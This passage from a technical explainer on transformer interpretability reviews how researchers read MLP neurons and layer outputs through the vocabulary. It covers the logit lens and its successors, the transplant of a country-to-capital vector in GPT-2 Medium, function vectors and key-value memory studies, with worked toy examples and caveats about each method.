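The neuron therefore multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by a token-specific factor. In the toy model, neuron 1 has an activation of 3 and an output direction of (0.5, −0.5), so the factor is $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, for "Paris" and $e^{-1.5}$, about 0.22, for "Rome" and "the". After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the probability of "Paris" rises from 25.9% to 87.6%, as before.

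A positive score raises a token's unnormalised probability, and a negative score lowers it. Geva and colleagues write that the score does this to the probability itself, but that isn't always true after rescaling. A token's final probability rises only if the neuron multiplies it by more than the average factor, weighted by the current probabilities. For example, if two tokens start at 50% each and a neuron multiplies them by 1.5 and 3, the first drops to 33% despite its positive score.

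In the exponent, $u_t \cdot v_i$ is fixed and ranks the whole vocabulary, while the activation $a_i$ varies with the input. Because $a_i$ is the same for every token in the vocabulary, it can widen or narrow the gaps between tokens' scores or, if negative, reverse the ranking. GPT-2's activation function allows slightly negative values, and Geva and colleagues sometimes found neurons with negative activations among the ten largest contributors to a layer's output. In gated models, where activations can be strongly negative, the bottom of a neuron's ranking matters as much as the top.

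The derivation leaves out normalisation. To check whether this matters, Geva and colleagues normalised GPT-2's output directions before projecting them and compared the top 30 tokens with the original lists. The average overlap was 64.5% (tokens in both lists divided by tokens in either), compared with almost none for random vectors. Most of a list therefore stays the same, but individual entries near its lower end are weak evidence. The formula also covers only the neuron's direct effect.

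### Whether people can read the lists

Geva and colleagues then tested whether each neuron's favoured tokens have anything in common. They randomly chose 10 neurons from each layer of two models: the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia with whole words as tokens. Graduate students in natural language processing read each neuron's top 30 tokens and described any pattern that covered at least four of them. One neuron's list included "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another's consisted of relative pronouns such as "which" and "whom".

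The annotators also examined the top tokens for whole MLP outputs and for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The table shows the share of top tokens they linked to a concept.

| Vector | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron output directions | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs, ignoring stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs, counting them | 46% | 39.4% |

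In GPT-2 this comes to about 11 of the 30 tokens (36.7%) for a real neuron and about 5 for a random vector. People evidently find patterns in noise, so the 36.7% is less impressive than it would look without the comparison. The gap is wider for meaning-based concepts alone, at 24.9% against 4%. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, because patterns such as "villages in Europe near rivers" are hard to spot in a list of words. That may be so, but a list still isn't useful to a reader who can't see its pattern.

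Whole MLP outputs were less readable than single neurons, and most of the patterns in them were stopwords and punctuation. This is a problem for the method because the whole output is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Reading only the largest contributions doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves most of the output undescribed. In the larger models used for the next experiment, the ten largest contributions typically made up around 5% of the summed length of all the neurons' contributions, and just over 10% in some layers, which is a large share for 0.24% of the neurons.

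### Promotion and elimination

A token can reach the top of the ranking because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. To find out which, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 sentences through WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 and applied the logit lens before and after each MLP layer. They looked for saturation events, in which the model's eventual prediction moves to the top of the ranking and stays there, and elimination events, in which the top-ranked token drops furthest. For each event, they recorded the score $a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$ that each of the ten largest contributing neurons gave that token.

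In GPT-2, a token that rose to the top had a mean score of 1.3, with an average maximum of 8.5 and minimum of −4.9. A token that lost first place had a mean score of 0.1, with an average maximum of 4.0 and minimum of −3.6. WikiLM showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. Geva and colleagues conclude that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that leading tokens lose their place because others overtake them.

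Winning tokens were also strongly suppressed by some neurons, as the minimum of −4.9 shows. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, some neurons sharply lowered the leading candidate's score. Geva and colleagues traced the most extreme scores to small groups of neurons, under 2% of the total, that promote either very common tokens or very unlikely ones. Gerstner and Schütze's finding that later layers tend to weaken the directions they detect is also consistent with suppression.

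The sign of a raw score is also partly a matter of convention, because only differences between logits matter. A neuron that adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" is equivalent to one that subtracts 2 from every other logit, but the first would count as promoting "Paris" and the second as eliminating the other tokens. Comparing rising tokens with falling ones is less affected by this, since a constant offset would tend to affect both. For a single neuron, it is safer to subtract the average score over the vocabulary or to report the score relative to a specific alternative token.

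### Raising ten neurons

If a list describes what a neuron promotes, forcing the neuron on should make the model produce more of it. Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2's lists for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten neurons in less than five minutes. One favoured "thank", "thanks" and "apologies", and another favoured "peaceful", "calm" and "trustworthy". They set all ten activations to 3 and let the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. An automatic classifier rated 30.8% of the continuations as toxic, down from 58.5%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

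In another version of the experiment, Geva and colleagues raised the activations of ten neurons whose top tokens the classifier had graded as non-toxic, and toxic continuations fell only to 52.7%. The subject of the top tokens therefore mattered, not just whether they were harmless. A filter that banned a list of words reduced toxic continuations to 46.9%. A method that lowers the probability of words associated with toxic text reduced them to 37.2%, with a smaller rise in perplexity, to 23.9.

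The intervention supports the interpretation of these output directions. It doesn't show that the neurons normally keep GPT-2's output polite, because a constant activation of 3 at every token is very different from their ordinary behaviour. Switching them off and measuring whether toxicity rises would have tested whether they do.

### Reading the other weights

A neuron's input direction has the same length as the residual stream, so it can go through the same projection. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to all the weight matrices of a transformer, mostly using GPT-2. Their argument starts from a matrix $U^+$ that undoes the unembedding, so that $U^+U$ is the identity. A neuron's input then becomes a sum over tokens:

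$$w_i \cdot x = \left( (U^+)^\top w_i \right) \cdot (Ux)$$

The vector $Ux$ holds the stream's score for each token, and the other factor holds the neuron's weight on each score. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace the exact inverse with the transpose because the top entries of a list made with the exact inverse represent the vector poorly. With the transpose, the weight for token $t$ becomes $u_t \cdot w_i$.

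In the toy model, neuron 1's input direction (1, 1) gives "Paris" and "the" a weight of 1 and "Rome" a weight of −1. Its output direction gives "Paris" a weight of 0.5 and both "the" and "Rome" a weight of −0.5. So a residual stream that already favours "Paris" or "the" activates the neuron, which then strengthens "Paris" and weakens "the". Dar and colleagues found that a real neuron's input and output token lists tend to resemble each other. An input list is only a hypothesis about what activates the neuron, and it has to be confirmed with examples of activating text. Projecting attention weights onto the vocabulary in the same way produces tables of token pairs.

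As further evidence, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary, which yielded words that express opinions about films. They also used the vocabulary to transfer a trained classifier's weights to a model that had not been trained on the task. In 30% of attempts, the result reached 70% accuracy on film reviews without any further training. Guessing would give about 50%, so the transfer preserved some of what the classifier had learned. The derivation ignores normalisation and biases, and it requires a model whose final step is a single matrix, as in GPT-2 but not in BERT.

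### Why the reading fails in early layers

The logit lens works much worse on models other than GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues report that it doesn't produce plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. The lens is also biased towards certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

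Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why the logit lens can misread early layers. Later layers may add a large vector that is much the same in every context, and the lens leaves it out. The coordinates also drift between layers, so a direction in layer 5 may mean something different in the last layer. Suppose an early layer of the toy model writes (0, 2) and the later layers turn every vector $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$. The logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "Paris" a score of 0, but the later layers turn (0, 2) into (2, 0), which favours "Paris".

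The tuned lens corrects for both. It gives each layer its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, which translate the stream into the coordinates of the last layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, while the model stays fixed. In the toy case, $A_\ell$ would learn the rotation, and "Paris" would rank first. The same matrix can also convert a single neuron's output direction, replacing $u_t \cdot v_i$ with $u_t \cdot A_\ell v_i$.

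A trained lens might rely on features that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested this at layer 18 of Pythia 410M by finding the directions that most influence the lens and erasing each one from the model's residual stream. The directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

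That result doesn't rule out shortcuts, which a tuned lens can learn because it is trained to predict the final output. If the residual stream at some layer represents the Eiffel Tower and the model looks up the city three layers later, the lens's linear map may already produce "Paris" at the earlier layer. A researcher would then credit the lookup to the wrong MLP layer.

### Newer tests and replacements

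Recent models show the same weakness in early layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the two lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The logit lens's top token matched the model's final prediction about 1% of the time in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3% to 10% in the middle layers, and 30% to 50% in the last fifth. A trained lens reached 28% to 33% at layer 1. Lombardo and colleagues infer that the prediction is present early in a form the unembedding cannot decode. Some of the trained lens's early success may instead come from learning which tokens usually follow the current one, which a linear map can do.

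Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, projected the MLP outputs of five 12-layer models of GPT-2's size onto the vocabulary and measured the angle between each projection and the model's final logits. The angle stayed near 85 degrees, almost a right angle, through most of each model and fell to about 55 degrees at the last layer. The last few MLP layers contributed almost all of the answer's logit, and the final one alone contributed about a third.

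A neuron can have a readable list and still contribute little to the next token, so this need not conflict with the annotation study, which found concepts in every layer of GPT-2. Early layers' lists may contain subjects that later layers use, as with "Marvel" and "armor" for "Iron Man".

Several new methods replace the plain projection. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ shifts the final stream at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

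$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens then applies the unembedding to $J_\ell h_\ell$. It isn't trained to match the final prediction, so it has less opportunity to learn shortcuts. Its top tokens can be words that the model may use later or never. For instance, "halfway" and "done" appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The readings are still noisy in the first third of the layers, and the basic version can only show concepts that fit in one token.

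In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) study learned features rather than neurons. They read each feature's input and output sides together and add its effects through later layers. This gave coherent tokens for features that were unreadable with the logit lens.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) keeps the logit lens but explains its scores with a sparse autoencoder trained on the rows of the unembedding. The autoencoder expresses each token's row as a sum of features shared with other tokens. After the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The features accounted for almost all of the difference. The leading ones concerned software defects, so they showed which sense of "bug" was involved, as a token list alone could not have done.

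Even a better lens can't establish what a component does. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained lenses for six kinds of activation, including MLP inputs and outputs, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they counted toxic tokens in the lens readings and then subtracted a toxicity direction from each kind of activation. MLP outputs showed the least toxicity in the readings, but modifying them reduced the model's toxicity the most. MLP inputs showed high toxicity, but modifying them made the model more toxic. The rank correlation between toxicity in the readings and the effect of modification was −0.43, which is weak evidence with six data points, but the results for MLP inputs and outputs are enough to rule out choosing which activations to modify by their readings alone.

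### Signs that a projection misleads

These signs should make a researcher doubt a reading:

- The reading has no random baseline. Random vectors got 16% in GPT-2, so a few related words in a list of 30 prove little. The random vectors should match the real ones in mean and spread, and the annotator shouldn't know which are which.
- The same tokens top every list. In *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ever came first, all of them generic filler. They came from a few coordinates with extreme values. For trained lenses, the training text can also influence which tokens appear.
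- The top tokens are incoherent. The layer may be too early for the lens, or the neuron may act through later layers without favouring any tokens itself. An unreadable list is no evidence that a neuron does nothing.
- Nobody looked at the bottom tokens. A neuron with a meaningless top and a bottom full of French cities may be suppressing those cities, or promoting them whenever its activation is negative.
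- The list is coherent, but removing the neuron changes nothing. It may rarely activate, its contribution may be too small to matter, or other neurons may write the same thing. The list still describes the output direction correctly, but it doesn't explain the behaviour under study.

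## Testing a layer's output by moving it into another prompt

To test what an MLP output does on its own, a researcher can save it from one prompt and insert it while the model processes an unrelated one. The patching experiments described earlier mostly use two similarly worded prompts, so the wording of the second prompt already leads the model to name a city. If the second prompt is nonsense and the model produces a capital after the insertion, the inserted vector must have steered it towards capitals.

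Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran this test in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. With those vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0. Their prompts give the capital of one country as an example and then ask for the capital of another, such as Poland. They applied the logit lens at the last position after every layer. The first twelve layers gave nonsense. "Poland" was the top token from layer 15 through layer 18, and "Warsaw" was the top token from layer 19 to the end. Within layer 19, "Poland" was still the top token after the attention layer had added its output, so it was the MLP output that changed the top token to "Warsaw".

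They divide this sequence into three stages. In argument formation, the word the question is about rises to the top of the ranking. In function application, the answer replaces it, as if the model had applied a function get_capital to "Poland". In saturation, the answer stays on top for the remaining layers.

The same sequence appeared in two other tasks. In one, the model has to name an object's colour with a capital letter, so it must turn "brown" into "Brown". In the other, it has to give the past tense of a verb, such as "abolished" for "abolish". Merullo and colleagues tested GPT-J, BLOOM and four sizes of GPT-2, ranging from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. Most models showed the pattern on prompts they answered correctly, with the switch about two-thirds of the way through their layers. The pattern was clearer in models with more layers, perhaps only because more layers give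 more readings and make it less likely that two stages fall within one layer.

The name "saturation" is misleading because an answer can keep its rank while losing most of its probability. A stable top token therefore does not mean that the model has stopped updating its prediction. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, repeated the measurement in the 12-layer GPT-2 small but tracked probabilities instead of ranks. As expected, the country became visible at layer 9 and its capital overtook it at layer 10, but the probabilities of both fell sharply in the last two layers. The researchers traced the fall to attention heads that bring in frequent words and to the last MLP layer, which pushes the stream towards an average token. Suppressing both effects raised the probability of the right capital from 5.53% to 25.93%.

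Later work found the first two stages in newer models, but not for every task. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied two-step questions. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the logit lens before the Spanish one. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name was not detectable. Intermediate answers were weaker in tasks where adding one fixed offset took the input's embedding to the answer's unembedding row ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). So a model can answer correctly without showing the stages, and their absence from a reading is weak evidence that it doesn't know the fact.

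### The transplant

The layer-by-layer readings suggest that the MLP output of layer 19 turns countries into capitals. The transplant tests this in three steps:

1. Run the Poland prompt and save the MLP output of layer 19 at the last position.
2. Write a prompt that repeats three random words and a country, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model continues the pattern with "China", and nothing in the prompt mentions capitals.
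3. Run the nonsense prompt, but replace the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 with copies of the saved vector, and check whether "Beijing" becomes the top token.

Merullo and colleagues did the same with one vector for uppercasing and one for the past tense, each taken from a single prompt. They also tried each vector on a second set of words: US states, words other than colours, and irregular verbs.

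| Task | Target became the top token | No real effect | No real effect, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% | 37% | 20% |
| Uppercasing | 53.5% | 4% | 5% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% | 22% |

Many targets rose without reaching first place. On average, a country's capital went from about 10th to 3rd, a state's capital from 17th to 4th, and the past tense of a regular verb from 7th to 3rd. These averages make the method look better than it is because they are based on reciprocal ranks, which count first place as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. The country capitals that reached first place contribute 0.213 to an average of about 0.33, so the others ranked much lower than 3rd on average.

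Moving a layer's output into another prompt is an unreliable way to control the model, but it gives good evidence about the vector. A vector saved while the model was answering "Warsaw" raised the ranking of "Beijing" in a prompt that had nothing to do with capitals. However, Merullo and colleagues compared the results only with the unmodified model. Replacing six MLP outputs with any vector might change the ranking of "Beijing", so a stricter experiment would also have inserted a random vector of the same length.

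The vector also worked in ordinary prompts. Without an example, GPT-2 Medium tends to answer in a full sentence, so its first token is "The" rather than "Warsaw". Replacing the MLP outputs of layers 19 to 23 with the capital vector raised the share of correct first tokens from 5.6% to 33.0%.

#### Where it fails

When the capital vector had no real effect, the country usually remained the model's top prediction. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model linked some countries only weakly to their capitals, especially countries that its training text rarely mentions. Sometimes the model produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Uppercasing worked worse when the capitalised word split into several tokens. For example, "purple" is one token, but "Purple" becomes "Pur" and "ple", and "Pur" also begins many other words.

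The result also depends on how many layers are replaced. Replacing a single MLP output raised the target by about the same amount at any layer from 18 onward, but not to first place. Merullo and colleagues chose the range of layers because it gave good results, so the transplant does not show that layer 19 alone produces the effect.

In GPT-J, the uppercasing vector worked well, but the other two had only weak positive effects. This may be because the layers to replace differ between models, or because GPT-J solves these tasks in a less general way. The evidence for a transferable capital-city vector therefore comes mostly from GPT-2 Medium.

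The pattern also seems limited to one-to-one relations, in which each input has one answer and no two inputs share it. Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens to six more tasks, three of them one-to-one. Two of those three showed the pattern ("able" to "unable" and "become" to "becomes"), while noun plurals showed it only some of the time. The other three tasks asked for a person's nationality, a country's official language, and the kind of thing an animal is. In these, the person, country, or animal never became the top prediction in the middle layers, even though GPT-2 Medium gave the right nationality for 73.2% of named people and the right official language for 71.2% of countries.

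### What a fixed vector can choose

The saved vector $v$ does not depend on the new prompt. Like any vector in the stream, it directly adds $(u_t \cdot v)/r$ to the logit of token $t$, where $r$ is again the scale of the last normalisation. Only $r$ changes with the prompt, and it scales the vector's contribution to every token by the same factor. So if the vector that produces "Warsaw" after "Poland" directly favours "Warsaw" over "Beijing", it also does so after "China". The preference for "Beijing" must then come from what the stream already holds or from later layers that respond to the insertion.

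The following example leaves out $r$ and the later layers. Suppose each copy of the vector adds 1 to the logit of "Warsaw" and 0.8 to that of "Beijing", and subtracts 0.5 from the logit of each country's name. "Before" means the logits without the six replaced layers' MLP outputs, and "after" means the logits with six copies of the vector.

| Token | Six copies add | Poland prompt, before | Poland prompt, after | China prompt, before | China prompt, after |
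|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | −3 | 9 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Warsaw | +6 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| China | −3 | 2 | −1 | 9 | 6 |
| Beijing | +4.8 | 1 | 5.8 | 5 | 9.8 |

"Beijing" scores highest in the China prompt even though the vector adds 1.2 more to "Warsaw", because "Beijing" was already 4 ahead in the stream. If both had started at 1, "Beijing" would end at 5.8 and "Warsaw" at 7. This could explain an error such as "Vienna" for Armenia.

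The example also fits the results for single layers. One copy brings "Beijing" only to 5.8, behind "China" at 8.5. Each further copy narrows the gap by 1.3, and "Beijing" takes the lead with the fourth. The top token changes abruptly although every layer does the same thing. Merullo and colleagues found a similar gradual rise when they tracked the logit difference between country and capital, so the sudden switch at layer 19 may come partly from looking at ranks.

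In the real transplant, later MLP layers can't have produced "Beijing", because the saved vector replaced all their outputs. Only the last few attention layers could still respond to the insertion. Much of the result probably came from the residual stream itself, since "Beijing" and its counterparts already ranked about 10th on average out of some 50,000 tokens in the unmodified model.

#### Evidence from other models

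Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found the same division of labour in Pythia-2.8B without moving any vectors. For prompts such as "plays the sport of", they added up the direct contributions of all MLP layers at the last position. Together, these contributions promoted many sports, the correct one no more than the others, and barely changed with the athlete named in the prompt. Certain attention heads supplied the specific answer by reading from the subject's position, and some of them did so regardless of the question. One head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for Jordan's country.

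In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found an attention head in layer 9 that passes the country to the last position and also adds some capitals itself. The MLP in the next layer moves the capital ahead of the country by adding its output to the residual stream. Yet that output is almost at right angles to the unembedding rows of both words, and the logit lens applied to it alone gave both a probability of zero.

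To find out how, Lv and colleagues approximated the MLP output as a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming stream, plus a constant vector. They then projected the constant onto the plane spanned by the two unembedding rows. The projected constant had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital, a value that a random direction in a plane reaches about 10% of the time. The full MLP output had a similarity of only 0.361, which is weak evidence because a random direction reaches it about 38% of the time. The constant's result is more convincing, especially as a similar analysis of GPT-2 large gave 0.821.

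*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) builds the same division into a mathematical model, in which an answer's vector is the sum of a part shared by all answers to the task, a part specific to the word, and noise. A task vector supplies the shared part, and the word in the question supplies the specific part.

Merullo and colleagues' vector is therefore better described as "raises capitals relative to countries" than as "retrieves the capital," which is too strong for the evidence. A researcher can test whether a vector does more than this by adding it to several prompts and measuring how much the logit of "Beijing" minus that of "Warsaw" changes in each. With $r$ held fixed, the direct effect changes this difference by the same amount in every prompt, so any variation in the change comes from later layers.

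Merullo and colleagues observed a restriction to one-to-one relations in their models, but adding a vector does not require it. In exact vector arithmetic, adding the same offset to two people's vectors can give "French" for both only if those vectors are identical. To predict "French", however, a model only has to give it the highest logit. If the residual stream for each French person already ranks "French" above "German", adding one vector that raises the logits of all nationalities is enough.

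### Recalling an answer and copying it

Merullo and colleagues also tested when a model needs its later MLP layers. They wrote two versions of the colour task that differ in one letter. The model has to change "brown" in the question to "Brown" if the example answer is "Silver", but can copy it unchanged if the example answer is "silver". They then removed MLP layers step by step, starting from the top of the model.

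Removing 24 MLP layers, with a total of 39 billion parameters, from BLOOM lowered its accuracy by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when it had to capitalise the word, but by only 17 points when it could copy the word. The other models showed the same pattern, as did the capitals task, in which the copying version first states that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. In one such prompt, GPT-2 Medium ranked "Warsaw" first from layer 16 onwards and never ranked "Poland" first.

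They conclude that MLP layers retrieve what the model learned in training, while attention layers copy from the prompt. The BLOOM figures support a slightly different claim, because capitalising a word changes its form without recalling a fact about it. Copying may also survive more damage of any kind because it is the easier task.

An experiment on GPT-2 Medium makes general damage a less likely explanation. With roughly the top third of its MLP layers removed, the model got 4.5% of the capitalising prompts right, compared with 41% when intact. Replacing each missing output with the fixed uppercasing vector raised accuracy to 29.5%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Subtracting the vector instead lowered accuracy to 0%. Much of those layers' contribution to this task was therefore a push in the same direction for every colour.

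### Whether other methods find the same vectors

#### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted vectors from attention heads rather than MLP layers. They gave the model many prompts, each with ten examples of a task, and averaged each head's output at the last position. They then inserted each average into prompts with shuffled example answers and selected the heads whose averages most raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs. In GPT-J, it combines ten heads, mostly in the early-middle layers.

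Adding this vector at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 makes the model perform the task without examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and accuracy on the capitals task reached 83.2%. In Llama 2 70B, the average rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model can answer when given examples.

The logit lens turns the capitals function vector into "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", which makes it look much like the MLP vector. Todd and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that function vectors work differently:

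- They have almost no effect in late layers, where the MLP vectors work best.
- The tokens they favour don't account for their effect. Todd and colleagues constructed vectors that matched the function vector's scores over the whole vocabulary almost exactly, but these reached only 29.0% for capitals.
- A single function vector can produce opposites in both directions, which a simple offset can't do.

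To see the third reason in terms of logits, suppose the stream gives "big" a logit 2 higher than "small" in one prompt and 2 lower in another. A vector must raise "small" relative to "big" by more than 2 to reverse the first order, and lower it by more than 2 to reverse the second. No fixed vector can do both through its direct effect, so later layers must carry out the task.

The two kinds of vector could still be part of the same process. A function vector might indicate early in the model that the prompt calls for a capital, and a later MLP layer might then raise the logits of all capitals. This would fit the depths at which each works, but neither experiment traces a function vector's effect on MLP outputs.

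Other researchers take a task vector from the whole residual stream instead of from selected heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the difference. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compared the two approaches in newer models and concluded that they extract similar information. However, its function vectors did not make Gemma 3 perform the task without examples, so they do not work in every model family.

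#### Linear relation decoding

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated everything the model does between the subject and the answer with one linear formula:

$$\hat{o} = \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer, after subject enrichment, and $\hat{o}$ estimates the final stream from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix $W$ is the average derivative of the final stream with respect to $s$ over eight examples. The vector $b$ is fixed, and the constant $\beta$ corrects for the method's tendency to underestimate changes. Each relation requires its own $W$ and $b$.

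In GPT-J, the formula's top token matched the model's more than 60% of the time for almost half of 47 relations, but the formula failed completely on others. No linear method matched more than 6% of the answers about company CEOs, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that names of people and companies form too large a set for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

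This formula describes a larger part of the computation than the capital vector does, including the attention layers that carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt. It can also select the answer itself, because $Ws$ differs between China and Poland. A version inspired by Merullo and colleagues' work only adds a fixed vector to $s$, and it matched the model less often. This result is at most weak evidence against the capital vector, because that vector acts much later and on a different position.

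#### Concept and token subspaces

The best candidates for a match come from *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), which uses two kinds of attention head in Llama-2-7B, one that copies the meanings of words and one that copies exact tokens. A head's weights determine which information it takes from the stream. Summing the weight matrices of 80 meaning-copying heads gives a single matrix that extracts meaning from a stream vector and drops much of the rest.

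They ran "She travelled to Athens" through the model, did the same for Greece, China and Beijing, and took the vector for each place name. They then applied the matrix to each vector, calculated "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China", and looked for the nearest word. For capitals, this gave the right city 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw stream vectors. The token-copying heads worked better for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding". The arithmetic failed for opposites, as it must with any fixed offset.

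On the project page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that "Athens" minus "Greece" and the MLP layer's capital vector may be the same vector. Both occur in the middle to late layers, and adding either one turns a country into its capital. Late MLP layers might have learned to write in the directions that the meaning-copying heads use. This is plausible, but the two vectors come from different models and could behave similarly without being the same. To test this, one could extract both from one model, compare their directions, and check whether "Athens" minus "Greece" also works in the nonsense prompt.

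Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, found related evidence in six models with up to 32 billion parameters. They reduced the residual stream to 30 directions and tried to predict the answer's coordinate along each direction from the coordinates of the question word and the separator before the answer. For capitals, the three best directions in each model had an average $R^2$ of 0.89 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 when the answers were shuffled. In four of the models, changing the stream at the last separator along those three directions altered the predicted capital in 72% of cases in Gemma 3 27B and in at least 96% in three older models. Equally large changes along the three worst directions altered it in at most 25%. The best directions therefore influence the answer, but the experiment changed the stream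 as a whole, so it does not show whether MLP layers or attention heads write to them.

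## Finding what activates a neuron

The capital-city vector from the previous section is the combined output of thousands of neurons, and the layer produces it after "Poland" because of how strongly each one activates there. To find what activates a neuron, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and look for a pattern in the texts with the highest activations.

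### Neurons as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared the MLP layer to a neural memory, an earlier design that stores pairs of vectors called keys and values. The memory takes the dot product of its input with every key, turns the results into weights and returns the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Memory}(x) = \sum_i \text{softmax}(x \cdot k)_i\, v_i, \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

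The keys correspond to input directions and the values to output directions. The softmax makes the memory's weights sum to one, whereas any number of neurons in an MLP layer can be strongly active at once, or none. The resemblance between the memory and the MLP layer is purely formal and would hold even if the layer had random weights. The empirical claim is that each trained key detects a recognisable pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

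Geva and colleagues tested this on WikiLM, the Wikipedia model from the study of token lists. It has 65,536 MLP neurons across 16 layers. They computed the activations of ten neurons in each layer on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most, called its trigger examples, and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

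The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned wording, and a neuron's prefixes often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes" for one neuron in layer 1. Topics were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to prefixes that described TV shows but had little wording in common.

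In the list for one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes end in "press". Some are about pressing a button ("It requires players to press") and others about journalists ("Groening told the press"), so the neuron seems to detect the word rather than either meaning. The annotator also marked four prefixes as related to news, three of which end in "press". Three other prefixes fit neither pattern, and two of them end in "switched". Because patterns can overlap, an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't mean that a typical neuron has 3.6 unrelated triggers.

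Three matches out of 25 is a lenient threshold, and only one person annotated each neuron. Geva and colleagues considered three matches unlikely in randomly drawn sentences, but they didn't give the annotators any random lists. They also tested the difference between layers without annotators, by deleting one token from the top 50 prefixes of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers. This fits the finding that neurons there depend less on the exact wording at the end of the text.

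#### From the trigger to the next token

To test the claim about values, Geva and colleagues projected each output direction onto the vocabulary and compared its top token with the word that followed the neuron's most activating prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the share of matches rose from layer 11 onward and reached 3.5%. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

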